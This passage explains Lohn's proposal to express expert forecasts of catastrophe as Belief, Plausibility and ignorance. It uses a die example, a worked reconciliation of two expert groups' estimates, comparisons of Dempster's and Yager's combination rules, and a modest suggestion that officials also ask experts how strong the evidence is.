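Lohn thinks a single probability of catastrophe hides how little the expert knows, and illustrates this with a die. You have seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those faces alone, you might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. But you can be sure of only one star, so your *Belief* in a star, in a technical sense, is 1/6. Up to four faces could have stars, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6, and the gap between the two measures how much you don't know.

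Lohn would therefore have experts divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. He shows that the two groups in the adversarial collaboration could have the same Belief in catastrophe despite starting medians of 25% and 0.1%. Suppose both groups assign 0.05% to certainty of catastrophe. If the concerned group assigns 0.15% to certainty of safety and the rest to ignorance, its probability of catastrophe is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.15), or 25%. If the sceptics assign 49.95% to certainty of safety and the rest to ignorance, their probability is 0.05/(0.05 + 49.95), or 0.1%. The groups would then disagree only about the evidence for safety. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the groups to divide their answers this way.

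The difficulty is in combining the experts' answers. If Lohn's two experts, at 15% and 20%, assign all the remaining probability to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If they assign it all to safety, Dempster's rule gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility, while Yager's rule gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and that experts may be no better at stating their ignorance than at stating a probability. A government also can't easily base a decision on a range from 3% to 32%, unless it chooses a policy that works at both ends or decides which end to act on.

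His more modest practical proposal is that officials who ask for a probability also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe happening. If an expert says 25% because there is almost no evidence either way, officials have a good reason to pay for research. They have less reason to expect research to change the figure if the expert reached it by weighing strong evidence on both sides.
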